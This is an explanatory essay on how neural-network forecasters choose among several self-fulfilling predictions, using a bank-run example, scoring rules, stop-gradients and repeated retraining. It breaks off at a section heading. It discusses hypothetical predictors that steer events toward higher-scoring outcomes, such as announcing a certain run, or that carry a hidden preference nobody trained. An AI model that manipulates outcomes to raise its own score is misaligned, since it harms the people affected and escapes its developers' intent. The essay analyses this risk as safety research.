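# How a neural network chooses among several self-fulfilling forecasts: arbitrary choice, simplicity bias or hidden preference

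## Why several forecasts can all be accurate, and when training cannot choose between them

A self-fulfilling forecast is one that is accurate once people have heard it and acted on it. Bank runs are the usual example. If a trusted newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors withdraw their money, which may bring the bank down. If the newspaper reports that the bank is sound, depositors leave their money in and the bank survives. Either report may therefore turn out to be accurate. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such prophecies in 1948, and social scientists and philosophers have argued ever since about how much they hinder prediction.

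The same problem arises when the forecaster is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network's forecasts score better against outcomes. If only one forecast would prove accurate, successful training pushes the network towards it. But when several forecasts would prove accurate, they may all score equally well, and something other than the score then determines which one the network outputs.

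### Forecasts that move the thing they forecast

A forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as a run on a certain bank within the month, is a number p between 0 and 1, the announced probability of the event. The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that the event actually has once p is announced. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat because the weather does not depend on what anyone announces. For a bank run, f rises because a more alarming forecast frightens more depositors. It can also fall, as in the traffic example in *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), where drivers who hear that a route is clear switch to it and fill it up.

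A forecast p is self-fulfilling when f(p) = p. Such a forecast is called a fixed point of f. This definition includes cases where the forecast has no effect on the outcome. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever anyone announces, then 0.3 is the only fixed point and every other forecast is wrong.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast from a predictor that can influence outcomes honest if it is a fixed point. They do so because a reader who sees "30%" can plan on that number if it is a fixed point, but cannot tell how likely the event now is if the gap between p and f(p) has no known limit. They let f stand for either the predictor's own beliefs about what would follow from each announcement or the real process that generates outcomes during training. A network with a poor model of its audience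 can report a fixed point of its own beliefs that is not a fixed point of the real process, so ties between accurate forecasts mainly concern networks whose beliefs match the real process closely.

A forecast that keeps a bank open and one that closes it may both be honest in this sense, though depositors would much prefer the first. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that one could avoid this problem by consulting the predictor only where f has a single, desirable fixed point. How common such cases are depends on the shape of f.

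### Why at least one accurate forecast exists

It is not obvious that f has a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. For example, a forecaster might publish a probability of 20%, and the public's reaction might raise the probability to 30%. If she corrects her forecast to 30%, the public reacts to that and the probability moves again, possibly without end.

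Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect because nobody hears them, from public ones, which can alter events, and asked when a public forecast can still come true. Herbert Simon studied the same question that year for election polls, where voters may drift towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). All three found that a public forecast can still come true if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump.

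A graph shows why at least one forecast must be accurate if f is continuous. Suppose the forecast p runs along the bottom of a square and the true probability f(p) runs up the side, both from 0 to 1. A forecast is accurate where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because there f(p) = p. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because a probability cannot be less than 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because a probability cannot be more than 1. A curve drawn between those points without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal somewhere. Formally, f(p) − p starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero at some p. Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

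The argument holds even when the forecaster's successive corrections do not settle down. Whether a fixed point exists depends on the shape of f, and a forecaster who kept correcting could drift away from one that exists. Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem on this ground in *Reflexive Prediction*, where they complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood the theorem by starting from the regress of corrections.

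Without continuity, an accurate public forecast may not exist. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the published probability of a run reaches 0.5, which cuts the true probability to 0.1, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 0.8. Then every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, so none is accurate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that, unless the public forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

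A correct forecast may also exist that no forecaster ever finds. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole of f, including how many people will believe the announcement. Likewise, a neural network that cannot estimate its audience's reaction will usually miss every fixed point, so the question of which one it prefers does not come up.

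If the slope of f always stays below 1, f has only one fixed point, where its curve meets the diagonal. If it had two, a and b, then f(a) = a and f(b) = b, so the average slope between them would be 1. Banach's fixed point theorem gives a general version for forecasts over many outcomes. If f always brings two different forecasts closer together by at least some fixed proportion, exactly one fixed point exists. For a single probability, this means the slope must stay between −1 and 1, which is stricter than necessary because a falling curve meets the rising diagonal only once, however steeply it falls.

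Several fixed points therefore require an audience that strongly follows the forecast. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, a group of trackers can make a public forecast correct by believing it, even where no correct private forecast was available.

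### How a score rewards honest forecasts

A scoring rule grades a forecast after the event. S(p, q) is the average score of a forecast p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probability, meaning S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. Both definitions hold q fixed as p varies.

Two strictly proper scoring rules are common. If a forecast gives an event probability p, its quadratic score is twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus [p² + (1 − p)²]. This rule is equivalent to the Brier score, the usual measure for weather forecasts. If the true probability is 0.3, an honest report scores 0.58 on average, a report of 0.2 scores 0.56 and a report of 0.5 scores 0.50. In general, when the true probability is q, a report of p scores 2(p − q)² less on average than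 an honest report. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

A truthful reporter states the probability it believes, regardless of its score. A score maximiser picks the report with the best expected score, counting the report's effect on the outcome. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, both output q if the report has no effect. If the report does affect the outcome, so that f is not flat, their reports can differ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule there are reaction functions, some with only one fixed point, where a report that is not a fixed point earns a higher expected score than the fixed point does.

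### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate multiple fixed points with a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points, where f(p) = p, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because the product on the right of the formula is zero at those values. Elsewhere the product shifts the probability up or down. A forecast of 0.3 leads to a true probability of 0.246, so readers react to this moderate warning more calmly than it implied. A forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.821. Since f(0) = 0.081 and f(1) = 0.946, a run is still possible after a forecast of 0, and the bank still has a small chance of avoiding one after a forecast of 1.

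At a fixed point, the true probability equals the reported probability p, so the expected quadratic score is p² + (1 − p)² and the expected logarithmic score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Fixed point | Slope of f there | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 | −0.325 |

The slope of f exceeds 1 around the middle fixed point, as it must somewhere for f to have three fixed points. Suppose instead that only half the depositors react to the newspaper, and that without any forecast the chance of a run would be 0.3. The true probability is then the average of 0.3 and f(p). The slope of this average never exceeds about 0.62, so there is only one fixed point, near 0.25. By the same arithmetic, there can be several fixed points only if more than about 80% of depositors react.

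Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 get exactly the same score, and 0.6 scores worse. All three are equally accurate in the sense that matters to a reader, since each matches the true probability, but both scoring rules also reward confidence. When a forecast of 0.9 leads to runs nine times in ten, the forecaster has usually given a high probability to what happened. A forecaster who announces 0.6 will have favoured the wrong outcome four times in ten.

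The low score in the middle is a general feature of strictly proper rules. The Alignment Forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* states the underlying theorem, due to Gneiting and Raftery, for a single probability. A rule is strictly proper exactly when its honest score, G(p) = S(p, p), is a strictly convex function (its curve bends upwards everywhere) and S(p, q) is the height at q of the curve's tangent at p. Any point on a strictly convex curve between two others lies below the straight line that joins them. Since 0.6 is three-eighths of 0.1 plus five-eighths of 0.9, its score must be lower than the same mixture of the two outer scores, so at least one of the outer fixed points scores higher. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes.

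The exact tie between 0.1 and 0.9 depends on the fixed points being equally far from one half and on the rule treating "run" and "no run" alike. Propriety requires neither condition. For example, a developer could add one point to the quadratic score whenever a run happens. The bonus does not depend on the report, so the rule is still strictly proper, and a forecaster without influence on the outcome has the same incentives as before. In the bank's case, however, the honest scores become 0.92 at 0.1, 1.12 at 0.6 and 1.72 at 0.9. The developer has, perhaps without noticing, made a 0.9 chance of a run the highest-scoring accurate forecast.

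### Where training leaves a tie

A tie is a case in which training gives no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another. The most common cause is probably missing cases in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a network on the records of ten thousand banks, and no depositor at any of them ever saw the network's forecasts, so for each bank f is flat at some value q. The network will output q whether it predicts what will happen given its own forecast, predicts what would happen if it gave no forecast, or maximises its score. These policies agree on all ten thousand banks and earn the same score, so the developer has no grounds for telling them apart.

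Then the newspaper starts printing the forecasts. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.3, the policy that ignores its own influence reports 0.3, and the true probability becomes 0.246. A truthful policy that accounts for its influence could report 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. A policy that maximises its score reports whichever forecast scores best, which need not be a fixed point.

Rubi and Johannes make this argument about oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) trained by supervised learning on historical data. Their stock market example has the same structure as the bank run, since a trusted forecast of rising prices brings buyers and a forecast of falling prices brings sellers. They also describe a less obvious policy, in which the network predicts a world that contains some oracle without recognizing that oracle as itself. It may then model a copy of itself that models another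 copy, and so on, until it settles on a fixed point that nobody can predict. Or it may replace the copy's forecast with a fixed guess. With a guess of 0.3, the bank's network would report f(0.3), which is 0.246, and would not have to choose among fixed points.

News archives contain many forecasts that moved markets and elections, so a network could learn from them that forecasts can affect outcomes. But people made those forecasts, and the network's outputs during training don't change the recorded outcomes. These records can improve the network's model of f, but they don't reward one way of using f over another. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if all we know about a model is that its developers trained it on a prediction task, it could behave in any way on inputs unlike the training data. They propose working out what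 kind of predictor the training is likely to have produced.

Which forecast the network learns is a question about inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well. Every learner has one. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and expects 8 has passed over infinitely many formulas that also produce 2, 4, 6 but continue differently. One much-discussed inductive bias is the simplicity prior, which gives more weight to solutions with shorter descriptions. In the standard form, each additional bit halves the weight, so a 100-bit rule gets eight times the weight of a 103-bit rule. The lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions, and nobody has a definitive way to measure them for a neural network.

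A tie can also survive when the training data do contain the network's own influence, because two fixed points may score equally. A developer who computed the full expected score of each honest forecast for the bank would find 0.82 at both 0.1 and 0.9, which would not decide between them. But a small change breaks the tie. If the upper fixed point moves from 0.9 to 0.88, its quadratic score drops to about 0.79, and any method that compares scores then favours 0.1. Equal scores therefore rarely cause ties in practice, except where the situation is naturally symmetrical, as it roughly is when a price may go up or down.

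But much of ordinary training never compares scores, so forecasts can tie even when their scores differ widely. After the network gives a forecast and the outcome occurs, the update rule usually calculates how the score would have changed had the forecast been slightly different, treating the outcome as given. For the quadratic rule, the average push on a forecast p when outcomes occur with probability q is 4(q − p). Since q is f(p), the push is 4(f(p) − p). It is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, whether the score there is 0.82 or 0.52. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse several procedures of this kind and conclude that the fixed point each procedure reaches depends on contingent facts such as the starting point.

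Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's decomposition shows what the update rule omits. A change of forecast affects the score in two ways, which they call learning (a better or worse fit to present conditions) and steering (a shift of conditions in the forecaster's favour). Suppose the network reports 0.6, so that runs happen six times in ten, and consider a switch to 0.9. On present outcomes, the new forecast would score 0.34 and the old one 0.52, a learning loss of 0.18. Once readers react, runs happen nine times in ten and the score rises to 0.82, a steering gain of 0.48. The switch would raise the score by 0.30 overall, but the update rule registers only the loss. For a switch from 0.1 to 0.9, the learning loss and the steering gain are both 1.28, so the two forecasts score equally, and the update rule independently fails to favour either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo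 chambers, because the data that a forecast brings about never give a reason to change it, even if another forecast would score better.

Other training methods do compare the forecasts' scores. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a method that tries out different forecasts and learns the score each one actually receives, as some forms of reinforcement learning do, would move toward the forecast that scores best when its influence on the outcome is included. A developer who runs many training set-ups and keeps the one with the highest accumulated score might also favor that forecast, even if each set-up treats outcomes as given. How far training leaves a tie between forecasts therefore depends partly on how developers trained and selected the network.

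### What might break the tie

A tie-breaker is whatever determines which self-fulfilling forecast a network gives when several are tied. Rubi and Johannes leave open what it is. They consider an oracle that seeks the fixed point with the lowest entropy, meaning the most predictable outcome, and another that reaches a fixed point without choosing it for any objective, which they think could be safer.

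The possible explanations have different implications for the newspaper's bank. If the choice is arbitrary, accidents such as the initial weights decide between 0.1 and 0.9, and a second network trained with the same set-up might well choose the other forecast. If a learned bias towards simplicity decides, the network chooses the forecast it can reach by the shortest or most easily learned computation, and similar networks should tend to agree. A related view is that networks favour forecasts of simple or extreme states of the world, so they should choose a neighbouring forecast over 0.6 whatever the training method. If the choice works as a hidden preference, the network would lean the same way across banks, markets and elections, towards outcomes that no one trained it to favour and no test had revealed.

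## The view that the choice is arbitrary

The simplest account is that accident breaks the tie. A network adjusts its forecast until it is accurate, and which accurate forecast it reaches depends on where the adjustment started and how it proceeded. Oesterheld and colleagues give this account of predictors that fit their forecasts to outcomes without considering their own influence, and they see it as an advantage of such predictors. In the bank's case, whether the network announced 0.1 or 0.9 would depend only on which side of 0.6 its search happened to start.

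### Holding the outcome fixed

Training software adjusts a network using gradients, the rates at which the score would change if each quantity changed slightly. A stop-gradient is an instruction to use a quantity's value as usual but treat it as a constant when computing gradients. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no mathematical function does this, and that the notation refers to commands in two programming libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

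Ordinary training on observed outcomes treats each outcome as given, so it has a built-in stop-gradient. After a forecast of 0.8, it moves the forecast towards the resulting probability, 0.821, without accounting for how a higher forecast will also raise that probability.

The effect of this omission is easiest to see at a fixed point. At 0.6, the stop-gradient leaves no push in either direction. Without it, the quadratic rule gives an upward push of 0.49, because a higher forecast makes a run more likely, and a high forecast then scores better. A predictor that took this into account everywhere would forecast a run with certainty. The true probability would then be 0.946 and the expected score 0.892, compared with 0.82 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

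A network might also come to treat the outcome as fixed in its own computations. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, consider a network trained only on historical records. It may learn a good model of the world and learn to match its forecasts to that model, but steering events would never have improved its score. They picture such a network as having one part that picks the forecast that best fits the current belief about the event, and another that revises the belief to account for the forecast. The forecast and the belief both stop changing only at a fixed point. If the first part instead took into account how the second would respond, the network would be a score maximiser again.

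Nothing in this setup favours one self-fulfilling forecast over another. Oesterheld and colleagues make a related point using regret, the gap between the score a predictor earned and the best score available given the probabilities its own forecasts produced. They prove that, under mild conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if average forecasting error does. The forecasts need not converge. A newspaper that announced 0.1 in odd months and 0.9 in even months would have no regret in the long run.

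### Repeated retraining at the bank

Repeated retraining means fitting a predictor to the outcomes its last forecast produced, publishing the new forecast, and fitting again. Suppose the newspaper covers many banks like the one in the example and gives them all the same forecast, p. It then finds that a proportion of about f(p) suffer runs. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast that best fits those records is that proportion, so the newspaper publishes it next. Each new forecast is therefore approximately f applied to the previous one.

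The table follows two newspapers that start on either side of 0.6.

| Round of retraining | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.687 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.899 |

The slope of f at each fixed point explains the pattern. Close to a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from it by roughly the slope. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so a forecast of 0.11 leads to one of about 0.104. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so the distance shrinks more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so a small distance grows by about a fifth each round. In general, a fixed point attracts nearby forecasts if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is outside that range.

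The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting forecasts that lead to it under repeated retraining. For the bank, every start below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and every start above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A newspaper that started at exactly 0.6 would stay there in theory, but one that started at 0.601 would drift away, slowly at first, and reach 0.65 after about twenty rounds.

Because real records are finite, chance can affect the outcome more directly. Suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.62 and covers a hundred banks. The true probability of a run becomes about 0.624, but there is a better than one in four chance that fewer than sixty banks have runs. The next forecast would then fall below 0.6, and the newspaper could well end at 0.1 because of what a few depositors did in a single month.

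The size of each training update can also matter. Training usually moves a forecast only part of the way from p to f(p). Small steps never carry the bank's forecast across a fixed point, so they leave the basins unchanged, but very large steps can change them. If each update moved the forecast three and a half times the distance from p to f(p), forecasts near 0.1 would overshoot it by a little more each time and swing back and forth without settling, while forecasts near 0.9 would still converge to it. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that learning may fail to converge.

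Much of the theory of repeated retraining deals with cases that have only one stable outcome. For example, *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) considers several learners whose decisions jointly change the data. It proves that if this feedback is weak enough, there is exactly one stable outcome and retraining approaches it at a steady rate. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) also studies the conditions under which retraining converges.

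Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, studied training in very small steps when there are several points where it can settle. In their simplest example, the forecast concerns a yes-or-no event, and the true probability rises along a smooth curve from 0 when the forecast is 0 to 1 when the forecast is 1. Both extremes are self-fulfilling and earn a perfect score, so only the starting point determines which one training reaches. A forecast near 0.23 is also self-fulfilling, but the curve's slope there is about 2.2, so training moves away from it. Training that starts below this point leads to 0, and training that starts above it leads to 1. Dong and colleagues expect the starting point to have a large effect on where a learner ends up in many real deployments too.

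### When the network does the searching itself

The search described so far proceeds one published forecast at a time, but a network with a good model of its readers could run the same search inside a single computation. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a post about an imaginary predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, describes how repeated revision might lead such a machine to a fixed point by accident. The machine might also predict the whole series of revisions and publish its end point immediately. If the forecast were detailed enough, readers would see the series in it and might be able to avoid an unwelcome end.

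The network's first guess determines where its internal search ends. A network that starts from 0.3 and repeatedly applies its model of the readers gets 0.246, 0.195, 0.155 and so on down to 0.1. If it starts from 0.7, it gets 0.718 next and ends at 0.9.

The search method may matter as much as the guess. A network that checked candidate forecasts upwards from 0 would find 0.1 first, and one that checked downwards from 1 would find 0.9 first. One that worked outwards from 0.5 in both directions would find 0.6 first, which has the worst score of the three and is almost never produced by retraining. Newton's method, which solves equations by following the slope of a curve to where it should cross zero, also leads to 0.6 from either 0.55 or 0.65. Nobody knows whether trained networks contain searches like these, but if they do, the fixed point they reach could depend on the procedure, regardless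 of the score.

Rubi and Johannes make a similar conjecture about an oracle that takes the effects of its answers into account but aims only at accuracy on the current question. They think it would most likely output the first fixed point it encountered or, if it was aware of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. The choice is arbitrary only if the oracle stops at the first fixed point, and a network that could search thoroughly would presumably find several. Rubi and Johannes offer no proof or experiment to support the conjecture, and they describe the selection of fixed points as poorly understood.

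The case for arbitrary choice is stronger for a truthful reporter than for a score maximiser. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event would make its chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. A score maximiser would announce 80%, because the forecast further from 50% scores better on average. A truthful reporter could announce either, because it would believe either one once it had announced it. Something else must break the tie, possibly the order in which the network comes across the candidates.

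### Why an unoptimised choice might be safer

Even if a predictor's choice between a sound bank and a failed one is accidental, Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons to prefer it to a score maximiser. The predictor's forecasts are honest, so people can plan on them. It also has no objective that favours one outcome over another, so it does not steer events towards a goal that nobody chose.

The lack of an objective matters more when a predictor answers many questions. Suppose a hundred banks share the example's reaction function, and their starting forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Retraining would move about sixty forecasts to 0.1 and forty to 0.9, and about 42 banks would suffer runs. A score maximiser under the quadratic rule would announce a certain run at all hundred, and about 95 would suffer one. Under a slightly different reaction function the maximiser might have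 favoured calm at every bank, but depositors would have no reason to expect that. The maximiser is dangerous because it pushes in the same direction every time, for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare.

Still, 42 runs is far more than the ten or so that would occur if the newspaper always settled on 0.1. Treutlein and Hudson say that a predictor with a stop-gradient could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if fixed points picked at random are likely to be safe. The bank example meets neither condition.

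Rubi and Johannes give some reason to think that random fixed points will often be acceptable. A forecast affects events through the people who read it. If it predicts that they will do something and regret it, they will usually do something else, and then the forecast is not a fixed point. So fixed points should tend to describe outcomes that look good to readers. Rubi and Johannes also note that this argument can fail, because a person may gain by acting on bad news even though everyone loses when they all do. Their example is selling shares when a forecast predicts a falling market. Bank runs have the same structure, since a depositor who expects a run does best to withdraw early.

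Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a predictor with a stop-gradient may optimise outcomes while finding a fixed point. Retraining alone can move events a long way. Over twenty rounds, the forecasts of the newspaper that started at 0.65 raised the chance of a run from 0.66 to about 0.9, although each update only corrected the forecast to match the latest records. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence.

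### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call the choice arbitrary could mean that it is unoptimised, so that no objective ranks the self-fulfilling forecasts. They could also mean that a developer cannot predict which forecast the network will give, or that the network favours neither forecast. The argument for safety relies on the choice being unoptimised, and an unoptimised choice can still be predictable and lopsided.

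The claim that the choice is unoptimised fails if some other part of the training compares how the fixed points score, as happens when a developer keeps the set-up with the highest accumulated score. Oesterheld and colleagues also concede that training may set the right incentives on the training examples and still produce a network that pursues a different objective on new questions.

A developer who knows the bank's reaction function and the starting forecast can calculate the table of retraining rounds in advance, and so foresee the choice. But developers rarely know the reaction function. Dong and colleagues derive conditions that identify part of each basin, although they admit that the conditions are hard to check when little is known about how the data respond to the learner. Two networks from the same set-up may also start in different places. This uncertainty is not evidence that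 the choice is unoptimised, because developers would find it just as hard to predict the choice of a network with a goal that nobody had noticed.

In the simplest case, the network does not reach each self-fulfilling forecast equally often. If the starting forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the bank's network ends at 0.1 about 60% of the time and at 0.9 about 40%, because those are the shares of starting forecasts that lead to each. In Dong and colleagues' example, where forecasts of 0 and 1 both score perfectly, the event becomes certain from about 77% of starting forecasts and impossible from the other 23%.

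These shares also depend on how the random starting forecasts are distributed. Networks usually compute a forecast as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), then convert it to a probability. Random initial weights often give log-odds near zero, and so a forecast near one half. If the log-odds followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 79% of starting forecasts would be below 0.6 and lead to 0.1.

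The starting forecast of a trained network is not random. By the time the newspaper first prints its forecasts, the network has learned from past records to estimate how likely a run is when nobody has announced anything. A bank with a 2% chance of a run starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.1. If two banks start at 0.58 and 0.62 and readers react to both in the same way, retraining takes the first to 0.1 and the second to 0.9. Small differences like this one become much larger, but not at random, since the safer bank always gets the lower forecast.

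Errors in the records carry over in the same way. Suppose the developer trained the network mostly on years of crisis, so that it overestimates the chance of a run by five percentage points. Then the first forecast for every bank whose real chance lies between 0.55 and 0.6 falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and retraining moves it to 0.9. Runs then happen at those banks nine times in ten, so the new records match the forecasts and the developer can't detect the original error from them.

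## The view that simpler forecasts win

If the starting forecast determines where retraining ends, a network's inductive bias is an obvious candidate for what determines the starting forecast. The bias may also act in each later round of training. On this view, a network that could settle on any of several self-fulfilling forecasts tends to settle on the simplest, because networks learn simple solutions most readily.

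### An argument and its retraction

An early statement of this view came out of a mistake. The post *Predictors as Agents* describes a predictive model connected to a video camera in an AI laboratory. The model gives probabilities for what the camera will record next, and training pushes those probabilities towards what it does record. The researchers consult the predictions, which therefore influence what the camera records. Suppose two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will back him on some issue, he tries to make peace, and she backs him.

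The author first argued that the model would give whichever prediction it could score best on, and would then steer the laboratory towards predictable events even though its developers had trained it only to predict. The author later withdrew this argument in a note added at the top.

The note uses a model that can make two self-fulfilling predictions, A and B. It currently predicts A 70% of the time and B 30%. Whichever it predicts comes true, so about 70% of the new recordings show A and 30% show B. Training moves the model towards the recordings, but its shares already match them. Suppose B is much easier to predict in detail. Training will improve the model's detailed predictions of both outcomes, which start out worse for A, but it won't push the model to predict B more often.

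This follows from the logarithmic score. If w is the share the model gives to B, the score for a recording of B is ln w plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the details. For a recording of A, ln(1 − w) replaces ln w. Averaged over the recordings, the part that depends on w is 0.7 ln(1 − w) + 0.3 ln w, which is highest at w = 0.3. The details add an amount that does not depend on w, so the best share is 0.3 however well or badly the model predicts them.

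Suppose the details score −2 on average in A and −1 in B. The model's total score is then about −2.31, but it would rise to −1 if the model always gave B, so a score maximiser would switch to B. But ordinary training uses existing recordings, and on those, raising w, the probability of B, from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the score by about 0.08.

The retraction depends on the training method. A commenter on *Predictors as Agents* said that an algorithm that tries many random weight settings and keeps the best performer would favour the better-scoring prediction, and the author agreed. Another commenter described a procedure closer to gradient descent, which moves the prediction 1% of the way towards the answer that the latest simulated outcomes support. In the commenter's example, the prediction starts at 0.5, moves to 0.505 and eventually gets close to 1, although a stable answer at the other end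 would have scored better.

The author's note also concludes that a model should end up with a spread of self-fulfilling predictions that matches its learning bias, with more weight on simpler ones. In the comments, the author expected models to favour predictions whose probabilities are easy to compute, even if the events themselves are random, as with a coin toss. A prediction that is easy to compute may not bring about a simple state of the world.

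The two conclusions seem to conflict. If the model stays at 70% and 30% indefinitely, its shares cannot also move to match its learning bias. The note says only that the shares might drift, probably towards A.

### Learners that learn from one another

Research on how languages change offers a way to reconcile them. In iterated learning, each learner sees data that the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about where the data came from, and produces new data for the next. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of learners who all start with the same prior, the probabilities they give the possible hypotheses before seeing any data. Each learner revises these by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that made the data likely, and then draws one hypothesis at random according to the revised probabilities,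 called the posterior.

They proved that the probability of finding a given hypothesis in such a chain converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. To see why, suppose the last learner's hypothesis was a random draw from the prior. The data it produces then follow the very distribution that the next learner expected before seeing any, and averaging the posterior over such data gives back the prior:

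Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h), with the sum running over all possible data d.

Once a chain's hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to follow it. Chains that start elsewhere approach the prior because the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts in every round. The remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each round.

Repeated retraining has much the same structure, since each retrained network is a new learner trained on outcomes that the previous network's forecasts produced. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* makes this comparison for machine-learning systems that retrain on data they have influenced. The match is exact only if the outcomes follow whatever the previous learner's hypothesis implies. That holds in the 70% and 30% case, where every possible share of A and B reproduces itself.

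### How fast the bias takes over

Suppose B is the simpler prediction, and the network's bias amounts to a prior for B's share that is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for beliefs about an unknown proportion. A Beta(8, 2) prior has a mean of 0.8 and acts like a memory of ten earlier outcomes, eight of which were B. After x cases of B in N new outcomes, the posterior mean is

(x + 8) / (N + 10).

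Reali and Griffiths (2009) use this formula in *The evolution of frequency distributions* for a prior that treats two words for the same object alike. The formula works the same way when the two parameters differ.

Suppose B's share starts at 0.30 and each round of training uses ten outcomes. On average three of them are B, so the next share is (3 + 8)/20, or 0.55. The next round averages 5.5 cases of B, so the share rises to (5.5 + 8)/20, or 0.675. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.8. If each round uses 990 outcomes instead, the first round moves the share to (297 + 8)/1000, or 0.305, and each round closes only 1% of the remaining distance.

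| Round | Expected share of B, 10 outcomes a round | Expected share of B, 990 outcomes a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.348 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.617 |

Both conclusions can therefore be right. The shares hardly move over a few rounds with plenty of data, but they approach the bias over a very long series. With 990 outcomes a round, the gap between the shares and the bias takes about 69 rounds to halve, which is nearly six years for a developer who retrains monthly.

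Chance accounts for the drift that the note mentions. For example, a learner with no bias might copy the shares in its last ten outcomes exactly. If B's share starts at 0.30, there is a 2.8% chance that none of the next ten outcomes is B, and then B never returns. B's average share over many such chains stays at 0.30, so about 70% of them end up giving only A. By contrast, the learner with the Beta(8, 2) prior still gives B a share of 8/20 after ten outcomes without a B.

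Reali and Griffiths point out that learners who use the posterior mean follow an existing genetic model of random drift with mutation. They show that if the prior treats two words alike and carries about as much weight as a single observation, or less, one word will usually take over almost completely. In their experiments with people who learned words for objects, a preference for consistent naming did not show in one generation's answers but became very clear after a few generations. Likewise, a developer who tested a network once on a large dataset might miss a bias that would show after many rounds of retraining.

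The phrase "in proportion to the learning bias" fits learners that draw hypotheses at random from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners that always adopt the single most probable hypothesis, and noted that some researchers interpret gradient descent in neural networks this way. In their example, two languages agree on half of all objects, and speakers make an error 5% of the time. When the data do not distinguish the languages, the learner always adopts the one the prior favours. In the long run, about 95% of learners in the chain adopt that language, whether the prior gave it 60% or 90%.

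If networks behave like these learners, a slight bias towards the simpler prediction could produce a large majority for it, and we could infer little from the final shares about how strong the bias was.

### The same bias at the bank

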